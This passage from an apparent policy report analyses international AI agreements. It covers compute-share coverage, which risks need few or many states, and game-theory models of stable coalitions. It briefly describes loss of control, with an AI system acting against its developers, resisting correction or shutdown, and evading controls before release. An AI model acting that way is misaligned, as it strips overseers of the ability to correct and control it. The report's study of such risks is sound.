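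The weights also depend on how compute is defined. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also includes a chip's memory and how quickly chips exchange data. The faster growth suggests that newer chips are especially good at running agents, so a country with newer chips would probably have a larger share of agent capacity than of compute.

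Errors in China's share have a limited effect on these ranges. Suppose that counting the foreign cloud servers that Chinese customers use, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate, moved eight points from other countries to China, giving China 18% and the rest 10%. An agreement with only China would then cover 18–28% instead of 10–28%, and one with only the United States would cover 72–82% instead of 72–90%. The 28% maximum and the 72% minimum stay the same because they depend only on the American share. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States as China's would change both.

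Finally, the weights have to suit the subject of the agreement. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and shares of installed compute are a poor guide to a state's importance in them. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points to the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. If the Netherlands signs the San Francisco Declaration, coverage by compute will hardly change, but coverage of advanced lithography will rise enormously. Bean notes that critics of Pax Silica object to the absence of Canada and Mexico. Their absence reduces coverage by compute only slightly, but it could reduce coverage of minerals or manufacturing more.

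### What a coverage figure leaves out

Members may not do what they promised, even when coverage is high. The UN advisory body wrote that compliance with AI governance "often rests on voluntarism". In principle, an analyst could multiply each state's share by its rate of compliance, cᵢ, and report Σ sᵢcᵢ. If the United States carried out half of what an agreement required and China carried out all of it, their combined 82 points would fall to 46. If every other member ignored the agreement, the total would fall by at most 18 points. Nobody has reliable compliance rates for AI agreements, so the formula is mainly useful for showing whose compliance is most worth checking.

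An agreement can also score well on coverage because it requires very little. New Delhi has the highest breadth in the table and shares the highest coverage, but its depth is 0. The San Francisco Declaration scores higher for depth, but as 观察者网 notes, it has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) describes commitments that are mostly about protecting technology and infrastructure from theft, disruption and hostile control. A signatory could honour all of them while its companies trained any model they liked. The declaration's 72–90% is therefore coverage of supply-chain security, and quoting it as coverage of frontier safety would be a mistake.

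An agreement's coverage can change even when its membership does not. If next year's sales again make up about 60% of all AI compute and the United States receives 78% of them, as it did in the first half of 2026, its share of compute will rise from 72% to about 76% (0.4 × 72% + 0.6 × 78%). The San Francisco Declaration's minimum coverage would then rise by four percentage points, and the Shanghai organisation's maximum would fall from 28% to 24%. A coverage figure therefore needs two dates, one for the membership list and one for the compute shares. To see whether an agreement has gained coverage by recruiting members, an analyst can hold the shares fixed and update only the membership list.

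Companies are the largest omission from a count of states, since Stanford HAI reports that industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025. For example, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, which a count of states would miss, but Google and Meta did not. The US government did not join, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the talks.

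OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Paris Call, accounted for 48% of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. The states that signed it, however, hold at most 18% of the world's compute. According to Government.nl, the developers commit to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

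Developers are best listed in a separate column, with its own measure of capability. Adding company coverage to state coverage would be wrong because the two can overlap and a company's promise is a different kind of commitment. A company can withdraw from a voluntary declaration when complying becomes a burden, and the governments that signed have little power over developers based elsewhere. But leaving companies out would wrongly make the Paris Call look almost irrelevant to frontier AI.

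### What a correlation can show

The correlation coefficient is the usual tool for testing whether states with more AI capability join more agreements. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when high values of one quantity tend to go with high values of the other. The calculation below compares the UN advisory body's score out of seven for each of the 193 UN members with that state's share of compute. For simplicity, it divides the 18% of compute held outside the United States and China equally among the other 191 members.

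| Scenario | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Actual scores (United States 7, China 2) | 0.24 |
| China joins all seven | 0.26 |
| United States joins none | −0.04 |

If China joined the other five initiatives, all seven would include both leading AI powers, but the correlation would barely change. If the United States had joined none of the seven, the weak positive relationship would disappear, even with the other 192 states' memberships unchanged. The coefficient therefore depends almost entirely on US membership. Dividing the 18% differently does not change this much. If the other six G7 members held all of it, the correlation with the actual scores would be about 0.30.

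Removing the two countries with the most compute does not solve the problem, because the result would describe countries that together hold only 18% of the world's compute. It would also be hard to interpret, since rich countries can afford AI chips and are more likely to belong to the OECD. Wealth could therefore produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on joining. Keeping only the top two countries is worse, because two points always lie on a straight line. The correlation would be exactly 1 if the country with more compute joined more agreements and exactly −1 if it joined fewer.

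Comparing agreements instead of states has a similar problem. Across the seven agreements in the coverage table, the correlation between breadth and minimum coverage is 0.15, but it drops to −0.31 without New Delhi. Seven agreements are too few to show whether broad agreements generally cover more or less of the frontier.

A correlation can still describe who has joined so far, as long as the analyst publishes it with and without the United States, but it cannot show that capability makes a state more or less willing to join. The decisions of individual governments over time are better evidence on that question. The United States was the leading AI power throughout the summit series, so its capability cannot explain why it refused the Paris statement but accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. A new president took office between Bletchley and Paris, and the texts also differed.

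## Which risks depend on a few states and which on many

An agreement that includes both the United States and China covers at least 82% of the world's AI compute. How much the missing states matter depends on the agreement's aim, because the efforts of separate states combine differently for different risks. Their absence may hardly matter for slowing a race between leading developers, but one of them could be enough to defeat an agreement meant to prevent some kinds of misuse.

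### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Each state is therefore tempted to let others provide it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules by which individual efforts produce a public good. Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied them to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n participants, and X is the amount of the good that all of them get.

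| Rule | Result | Everyday example | International example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Saving water from a shared reservoir | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Keeping the front door of a block of flats locked | Eradicating smallpox |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Calling an ambulance after an accident | Deflecting an asteroid |

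*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources article written after the 2007 Bali climate talks, discusses climate change, smallpox and asteroids. The United States and China were the two largest emitters, but each caused no more than a quarter of the climate problem, so they could not have solved it without other countries. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts, the disease would have survived, whatever other countries had done. An asteroid is politically easier to deal with because a single capable country would have enough reason to deflect it alone.

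In theory, people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where nobody else can make up for a participant who does too little, and most under the best-shot rule, where one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary. When Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants choose one after another in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, the results strongly matched the theory. But a country may be willing to contribute and still lack the means. Barrett points out that some poor countries could not afford to eliminate smallpox without outside money.

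With AI, the good in question is often restraint. If any one developer could cause a global disaster, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, which makes restraint a weakest-link problem. The problem involves only the states where someone could cause the disaster. Suppose each of these k states has a 95% chance of preventing it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.95ᵏ, which is about 90% for two states, 60% for ten and 8% for 50. Real chances are not independent, since governments copy each other's safeguards and mistakes, but the calculation shows why the number of capable states matters so much.

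Incentives matter too. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, separate situations in which individual and collective interests converge from those in which they conflict. The last country with smallpox had a strong interest in eliminating it, because it could then stop vaccinating. A state whose rivals have all stopped building more powerful AI may instead see a chance to get ahead, and would want to stop only if it believed that such AI was likely to harm its own people as well.

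### A race among leading developers

In a dangerous race, developers cut safety work because they fear a rival will overtake them. The pressure comes from the closest competitors, so an agreement needs only the states whose developers are near the frontier, which today are the United States and China. The United States could do much to reduce this risk by itself, because the five leading developers whose chip use Epoch AI estimated are all American or have American parent companies.

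In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. The second figure is a rough guess about developers that are not yet close to the frontier. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. A third country would become essential to a pause if one of its companies came within months of the leaders.

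### Loss of control of a frontier system

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct it or shut it down. One such system might be enough to cause a global disaster, so a country's own precautions give it little protection if another country is careless. The risk depends on the states where someone could build such a system, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

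The number of countries that could host a training run above the threshold depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The frontier training run in this report's first example performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations and occupies 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Very few countries could host one. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations, partly because better algorithms keep making models of a given size more capable. About 290 H100s running at 40% of top speed could reach that ceiling in 100 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 290 would cost around $9 million, which almost any government could afford.

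American and Chinese restraint would remove most of the risk for now if only the largest training runs are dangerous, but nearly every country would need to show restraint if runs just above the proposed ceiling are dangerous too. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling out of caution and acknowledge that nobody knows how large a run has to be before it is dangerous. Better algorithms would increase the number of states whose restraint matters, while effective tracking of chips would reduce it.

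### Misuse of widely available models

The risk of misuse depends on a few states until a developer publishes a model's weights, and on many afterward. Before release, the developer's home government can require tests or forbid publication, so the states that matter are those whose companies build capable open-weight models, chiefly China and the United States. After release, the home government no longer has that power, and people in almost any country can run the model.

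Defence then depends on many more states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement, since attackers can operate from countries where the police leave them alone. Engineered disease is an even clearer weakest-link case because, as Barrett observes, a pathogen released in any country would threaten all the others. Because no country can rely on the rest to stop an attack, each is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

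Some defences follow the best-shot rule. One country can develop a vaccine, a software patch or a better method for controlling AI systems, and others can then use it. Such inventions could reduce the number of states whose restraint matters, if people adopt them. A new dangerous capability in small, cheap models would increase that number.

### Autonomous weapons

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that guardrails for military AI have to start with the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible unless those two agree. Their claim about diplomacy is plausible, and the two states are also the source of the risk of accidental war between them.

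The case for focusing on the United States and China is less convincing for cheap weapons. Drones that select their own targets do not need a frontier model, and armies outside both countries can build or buy them. A government will usually give up a useful weapon only if its likely enemies do the same, so the states that matter are the rivals in each region and the countries that export weapons to them. American and Chinese restraint would set an example but would not disarm anyone else. The number of relevant states will grow as these weapons get cheaper, but it would shrink if the weapons came to depend on specialised parts that only a few countries make.

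### Harms from everyday deployment

AI's everyday harms include biased hiring software, invasions of privacy and false information. The worldwide harm is roughly the sum of the harm in each country. But unlike a cut in emissions, a rule against biased software mainly protects people in the country that adopts it, so a government can achieve a lot without waiting for others. Kerry and colleagues expect much of the response to such problems to be national.

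Countries that import their AI have less control over it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how poorer countries rely on systems that are trained on Western data and often fit local conditions badly. A developer can ignore complaints from a small market more easily than complaints from its own government. So it matters whether the state where people use the system shows restraint, and often whether the developer's home state does too. Small countries could gain more influence by setting common requirements as a region. Controlling material that spreads across borders, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, also requires cooperation among more states.

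### The case for a small group

One argument for agreements among a few states is that most states have no frontier developer, so their promises to restrain one would change nothing at present. Small groups of like-minded states can also move faster, as Kerry argued against the UN count, and Kerry and colleagues expect them to cooperate most deeply. Scher and colleagues would have a council of the United States and China make the initial decisions so that the agreement could adapt quickly.

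The argument about speed supports having few decision-makers, but an agreement can still have many members. Scher's group wants as many countries as possible to join and accept the council's restrictions. United Nations peacekeeping already works partly this way. Barrett describes how the Security Council's permanent members have the most influence over which operations to support and pay most of the cost. This makes it easier to act, but other states push harder for a say as more of the cost is shared.

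Supporters also disagree about which states belong in the small group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint frontier project led by the United States, with partners such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The project might also require partners to join an agreement on securing chips. This group would agree more easily and would include much of the chip supply chain, but it leaves out China, the only close rival. The group could slow China by withholding chips, whereas a pact with China could commit each side to restraint in exchange for the other's.

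The US government has formed small groups of states on supply chains, but it does not want even a small group to restrain frontier AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration takes this position because it believes global rules would slow innovation and give China more influence, prefers to spread American standards by exporting American technology, and doubts that AI poses an existential risk.

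The United States has since taken the same position in smaller forums. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, a senior State Department official urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity instead of restricting it (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). The American objection is mainly to restrictive rules, so reducing the number of members would not by itself overcome it.

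### The case for breadth

The United Nations advisory body, which wants a global regime, argues that as AI spreads, the idea that any one state or group could control it will increasingly look like an illusion. Natorski records that the G77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China have demanded "full and equal participation of all States" in UN talks on digital policy.

China itself also argues for universal membership. At the UN in 2025, it warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. China's UN ambassador called the UN the platform for consulting other countries on major questions of AI governance, China Daily (2026) reported. CSIS attributes this position partly to self-interest, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. China has also founded its own organisation, which China Economic Review's *China establishes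 AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. These facts don't refute the argument for universal membership, but China's support for it doesn't show that China would accept strict limits on its own developers.

The two powers' rivalry may also make broad membership harder to achieve. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (August 2026) reported that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps.

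### Whether breadth requires every state

**Relocation of data centres.** If members restrict large training runs, developers may move them to countries that have not joined. Economists call this leakage, and Barrett describes the same effect with pollution controls, which raise costs and lead polluting industries to grow elsewhere. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a pact between the NATO states and China in which an outsider obtains enough chips to match the members' largest permitted run. Members might have little time to respond, since the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is expected to take 12.

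Few countries could host such a site, however. A site that draws a gigawatt continuously uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than many countries generate. The agreement would need to include the states with enough spare power, or control the chips that developers would install there. Relocation would be a reason to include almost every state only if the limit on training were very low.

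**Supply-chain and transit states.** Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of chip producers to track new chips and keep them from being smuggled out of monitored sites. This requires participation by the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, plus trading hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore. The list would need regular revision because smugglers can switch routes, but it would remain far shorter than the list of 193 UN members. Membership by every UN state would still not be enough, because it would leave out Taiwan.

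**Incident reporting** is a better argument for including every state. An AI system may fail first in a country that has no part in developing it, and one early report can warn everyone. Silence can be harmful, as Barrett shows with the SARS outbreak, which China initially kept secret. International health rules at the time required reports of only three diseases, and SARS was not among them. The United Nations advisory body proposed that governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that exceed their ability to respond.

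A reporting system can start before every state joins, since each new member adds information. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends starting with shared terms and compatible reports, which even rival governments can agree on, but stresses that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. That limits what the reports would reveal about frontier AI. If a model evades its developer's controls before release, the developer's employees may be the only people who know, and its home government is best placed to make them report it.

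The argument from legitimacy applies to all states, because people everywhere would bear the consequences of a global disaster and many already use AI systems built abroad. Okolo and Raji object that rules made by the leading AI powers overlook other countries' needs. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar quoted in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), says that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. A universal forum could give states that do not lead in AI a voice. But legitimacy does not require every state to ratify before the United States and China restrain their developers, and giving each state a veto could prevent restraint that most states want.

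Whether an agreement needs all states depends on what it limits. A race takes place at the frontier, so the number of essential states may stay small even as the states themselves change. A fixed capability, such as giving useful help with building a biological weapon, becomes available in more countries every year. An agreement to contain it could begin with the few states whose developers have reached that capability, but it would have to add other states before their developers reached it, and could eventually need nearly all of them.

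## What theory says about how many members an agreement needs

Even when a few states could contain a risk, each may prefer to leave the work to the others. Economists and political scientists model this temptation by assuming that every state follows its own interest and that no higher authority can punish it. The models help distinguish the number of states that must cooperate before cooperation leaves them better off from the number that will keep cooperating once they have begun. In the simplest case, both are the same small number.

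### The smallest group that gains

The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices in which one person's decision affects everyone else. Ice hockey players then went without helmets because their opponents did, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. States face the same kind of choice with a treaty. Negotiators can argue over any number of terms, but once they have a text, each state either joins or stays out.

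Schelling imagined n identical players. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, and each does better the more the others cooperate. Schelling's k is the smallest number of players who can cooperate and all end up better off than if nobody had, even if everyone else free rides. The free riders do better still, and the cooperators may resent them.

Whether k grows with the number of players depends on the activity. If k ship owners can gain by splitting the cost of a lighthouse, they still gain however many others use the light for free. In a crowded harbour, k does grow. Suppose the harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and owners who join an agreement sail a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must join, so that 30 of their ships and the 10 outsiders make 40. With 120 owners, all of them must join. Shared research on AI safety resembles the lighthouse,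 while a slowdown of frontier development is closer to the harbour, because outsiders can offset the members' restraint by developing more themselves.

### Why three states, whether there are ten or 190

A group of states can be worth forming and still collapse. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. The agreement must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

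In a simple model, a state that restrains itself loses c and gives a benefit b to every state, itself included. Since c is larger than b, no state restrains itself alone. If m members restrain themselves, each gets mb − c, which is at least zero when m is at least c/b. The members decide together and restrain themselves only if that condition holds. Schelling's k is therefore the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

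Let c be 2.5 and b be 1, so that c/b is 2.5 and k is three.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

Two members do nothing, because each would lose 2.5 from restraint and gain only 2. If a third state joins, restraint gives each member a net gain of 0.5, so the third state has a reason to join. If one of the three then leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero. A fourth state would get 3 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out, and any member of a group of four would leave for the same reason. Three is the only size at which members restrain themselves and no state gains by joining or leaving.

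The table does not include the total number of states, so the answer is three whether there are ten states or 190. However, the total gain for all n states is m(nb − c), so three members secure 30% of the possible gain among ten states but 1.6% among 190. Barrett's own two models are more elaborate, and one lets states punish each other over many rounds, but both led to the same conclusion that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem.

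The model also implies that broad agreements form where there is least to gain from them, so a long list of members does not necessarily mean that an agreement achieves much. With ten states and b at 1, a cost of 9.5 produces a stable group of all ten, but each gains only 0.5, or 5 in total. A cost of 1.1 produces a stable group of only two, but the total gain across all ten states is 17.8, out of a possible 89.

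Climate economists have found much the same with less crude assumptions. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modeled countries that choose how far to cut emissions, with costs that rise as the cuts deepen. When the countries were identical, stable groups again had two or three members, however many countries there were. Ten countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus called this the "small coalition paradox".

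Real treaties often have many more members than the standard model predicts. Osmani and Tol point out that the model cannot explain agreements as large as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Several changes to the model can produce larger or more effective groups.

### Unequal states and side payments

Suppose that two of ten states are far ahead of the rest. A leader that restrains itself loses 10 units and gives 6 to every state, including itself. Each of the other eight still loses 2.5 by restraining itself and gives every state 1. If both leaders restrain themselves, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other would stop too, because continuing alone would leave it with 6 − 10 = −4, so neither has a reason to leave. A small state gets 12 by staying out and 10.5 by joining. The stable agreement therefore has only two members, yet it gives every state 12 of the 20 units of benefit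 that universal restraint would provide, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier group of three identical states.

Nordhaus finds a similar pattern when countries differ in size. They pair up in order of size, the largest with the second largest. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate deal between the United States and China could be an example.

Side payments can recruit states that would otherwise stay out, but only if the states that pay can bind themselves to stay in. In the example with identical states, a fourth member would give the first three an extra 1 each but would itself lose 1.5 by joining. If each of the three pays it slightly more than 0.5, all four gain. But any of the original three could then do better by leaving. The other two and the recruit would still benefit from restraining themselves, so the leaver would get 3 instead of about 1.

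Payments also give members something to fight over. Nordhaus imagines three regions that divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. If they start with 100 each, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which can then offer one of the two a better deal. A majority can overturn any division in this way. States also need different amounts of persuading. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that making every state the same offer wastes incentives on those that would have complied for less, while separate deals take more work to negotiate.

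### Penalties for outsiders

A penalty for non-members can remove the incentive to free ride. If all ten identical states have joined, each gets 7.5, and one that leaves gets 9, so any penalty above 1.5 makes leaving worse than staying. This threshold is c − b, whether there are ten states or 190. Three members may be unable to impose a penalty that large, but nine probably can, so a club that relies on penalties needs a large enough group at the start.

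In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, members commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in a 15-region model of the world economy, combining four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 and $25 a ton, low tariffs brought in all or most regions, and at $50 a 5% tariff almost achieved the target. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, which shows that a more demanding agreement can achieve less. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and a small club could not penalise them much.

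A tariff on non-members can reverse a country's incentive to join. If the carbon price were $25 and the club already contained the other high-income countries, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off by joining without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off by joining if members charged non-members a 4% tariff.

A club's threat to charge tariffs on outsiders is credible because small tariffs benefit the countries that charge them, at least in the trade model that Nordhaus used. Most other punishments between states hurt the punisher too. If members suspend restraint to punish one defector, for example, they all lose the benefits of that restraint. But Nordhaus's results assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants changes to trade law that would forbid retaliation. That assumption is hard to accept when the outsider is the United States or China. Members of an AI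 club might withhold chips instead of charging tariffs, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. But a club without the United States would have little to withhold from it, since the United States already has most of the world's AI compute.

### Minimum participation rules

An entry-into-force rule can hold a large group together without penalising anyone. Suppose a treaty among the ten identical states binds nobody until eight have ratified it. If exactly eight ratify, each gets 5.5, and a member that drops out gets nothing because the treaty lapses. The two outsiders get 8 each and would get 6.5 by joining, so they stay out. The group of eight is therefore stable, whereas without the rule it would shrink to three.

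Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why governments that hope to free ride would agree to a minimum participation rule. In their three-stage model, countries choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. Some but not all countries sign, and the minimum sustains that group. The model also explains why countries that do not intend to sign accept the rule. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 8 if the rule requires eight members and only 3 without a rule.

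The minimum works only if governments believe that the treaty would lapse without enough members. If one of the eight refuses to ratify, the other seven could each still gain 4.5 by going ahead without it, and the state that refused would get 7 instead of 5.5. A government that expects the others to go ahead will therefore hold out. Nearly all environmental treaties contain a minimum, but *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tested such rules in laboratory experiments, noted that little was known about how they affect cooperation.

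A minimum number also treats all states alike. In the example with two leaders, the eight small states could meet a rule requiring any eight ratifications, but together they would provide only 8 of the 20 units. A rule that names the leaders, or requires a share of total capability, would avoid this but give each leader a veto.

### The dispute over breadth and depth

The models above mostly take members' obligations as given and predict which states join. Negotiators settle both at once, and many scholars believe they can attract more members only by weakening the obligations.

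Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, questioned the optimism drawn from the finding that states usually comply with treaties. They argued that states often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. In one of their examples, states reached consensus on a plan to protect the Mediterranean by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

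Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) concluded in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that it can be better to start with the most committed states and admit others in order of their enthusiasm. They pointed to the European Union and to twenty environmental agreements. The reasoning depends on how members vote. Imagine eleven states in a row, from the one that wants the strictest common policy to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven are founding members and decide by simple majority, the sixth state gets the policy it wants. If only the first five are founding members, the third state does, and the policy is stricter.

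Requiring a supermajority for later changes can protect the policy the founders chose. Suppose the five founders admit the sixth, seventh and eighth states, and any change now needs two-thirds of the votes. Five of the eight members would like a looser policy, but they need six votes, so the strict policy survives, provided the newcomers still gain enough to join on those terms. If all eleven states were members, eight would want to loosen the policy, and eight votes would be enough.

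Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If terms can differ, a reluctant state can commit to less without weakening anyone else's commitment. Gilligan worked through a case with five polluting states, one of which drafts the treaty. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2.

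| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that drafts the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Including the laggard as the fifth member makes the treaty deeper. The others benefit a lot from its cut, so three of them accept much larger cuts in return, and only the drafting state cuts slightly less.

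Gilligan acknowledges that the result also depends on assuming that a treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can refuse and still enjoy the others' cuts. The fifth state would prefer to be left out. Setting different terms for different states removes the conflict between breadth and depth but doesn't solve free riding.

The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Euro members share one money supply, so an inflation-prone member affects all the others, and governments argued about limiting the first group to a "hard core". The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set a separate emissions limit for each country with a target. An agreement on frontier AI could set a common policy, such as a single ceiling on the size of training runs, or give countries separate compute allowances, similar to Kyoto's targets.

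The trade-off between breadth and depth may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it is present when a group of states first makes a trade agreement but absent from the group's follow-up agreements. Where breadth and depth do conflict, breadth can be the better choice. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones.

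### What ratification records show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They counted the states that had ratified each one by 2006 (from one to 180) and recorded from its text whether it had certain features. Their statistical model controlled for each treaty's subject and how many years it had been open.

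| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical obligations | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, as the trade-off predicts, but treaties with monitoring or enforcement did not. Treaties that gave developing countries money and technical help had about 7.5 times as many ratifications as similar treaties that gave none. The assistance probably does not explain the whole difference, since negotiators are most likely to offer it when they already want nearly every country to join.

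Bernauer and colleagues concede that many of the enforcement clauses may be nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them. They also note that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, so the sample leaves out negotiations that failed because the terms were too demanding. The study counts every ratification equally, whichever state makes it, so it measures how many states join but not how much of the regulated activity they account for.

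Spilker and Koubi, two of the same researchers, reached a less encouraging result with different data. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 and found that both treaties they classed as "hard" and domestic requirements for a legislative supermajority deterred ratification. The two studies give good reason to expect that precise limits will reduce an agreement's membership somewhat, but they don't settle the effect of serious inspections.

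### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The assumption that states are identical is the one that fits AI worst. Schelling's model can handle some inequality, because a state that both causes and suffers twice as much harm counts as two players. But the United States' share of AI compute is far larger than its share of the harm from a global disaster would be. At the other extreme, states without a frontier developer can join freely because they give up almost nothing by agreeing to restraint.

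In these models, only the states with something to restrain matter, as Gilligan notes with the example of a treaty to clean up the Black Sea. An agreement can fail even when there are few such states. If only two identical states can build frontier AI and c/b is 2.5, each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 from a joint pause, and there is no third developer state whose participation would make the pause worthwhile. The other 191 UN members would get 2 each, so they would have good reason to pay the two to stop.

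Inequality among states also undermines the advice to start with the most enthusiastic ones. That approach works if the reluctant states matter little, but in frontier AI the United States is the most reluctant state and also has the most activity to restrain.

The models assume that every state knows c and b and agrees on them. A government that puts c at 2.5 and b at 1 needs two partners before restraint is worthwhile. One that thinks the danger is a quarter as large needs nine partners, and one that sees no danger will not join for the sake of safety, however many others do. Evidence about the risk could therefore change how many members an agreement needs as much as any of its terms could.

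The cost of restraint, c, is fixed in the simple model, but it may also depend on what rivals do. Suppose c is 2.5 for a state that pauses while its only rival races ahead, but 0.5 if both pause, with b still at 1. Each state then gets 1.5 if both pause and 1 if it breaks the pause, so neither wants to break it, and the main obstacle is trust. But if a state that races alone also wins a lasting lead worth 3, breaking the pause gives it 4. Schelling saw the same problem in whaling, where the catch available to an outsider grows as others hold back. Which case fits frontier AI depends on how much a developer gains from leading alone, and on how dangerous its government thinks that position would be.

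The group of three holds together because the other two members notice when one stops restraining itself. A member that could cheat in secret would gain a net 2 from the others' restraint, compared with 0.5 from complying. If discovery ends the agreement before the cheat gains anything, the expected return from cheating is 2 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of discovery. Cheating is then worse than complying only if q is above 75%.

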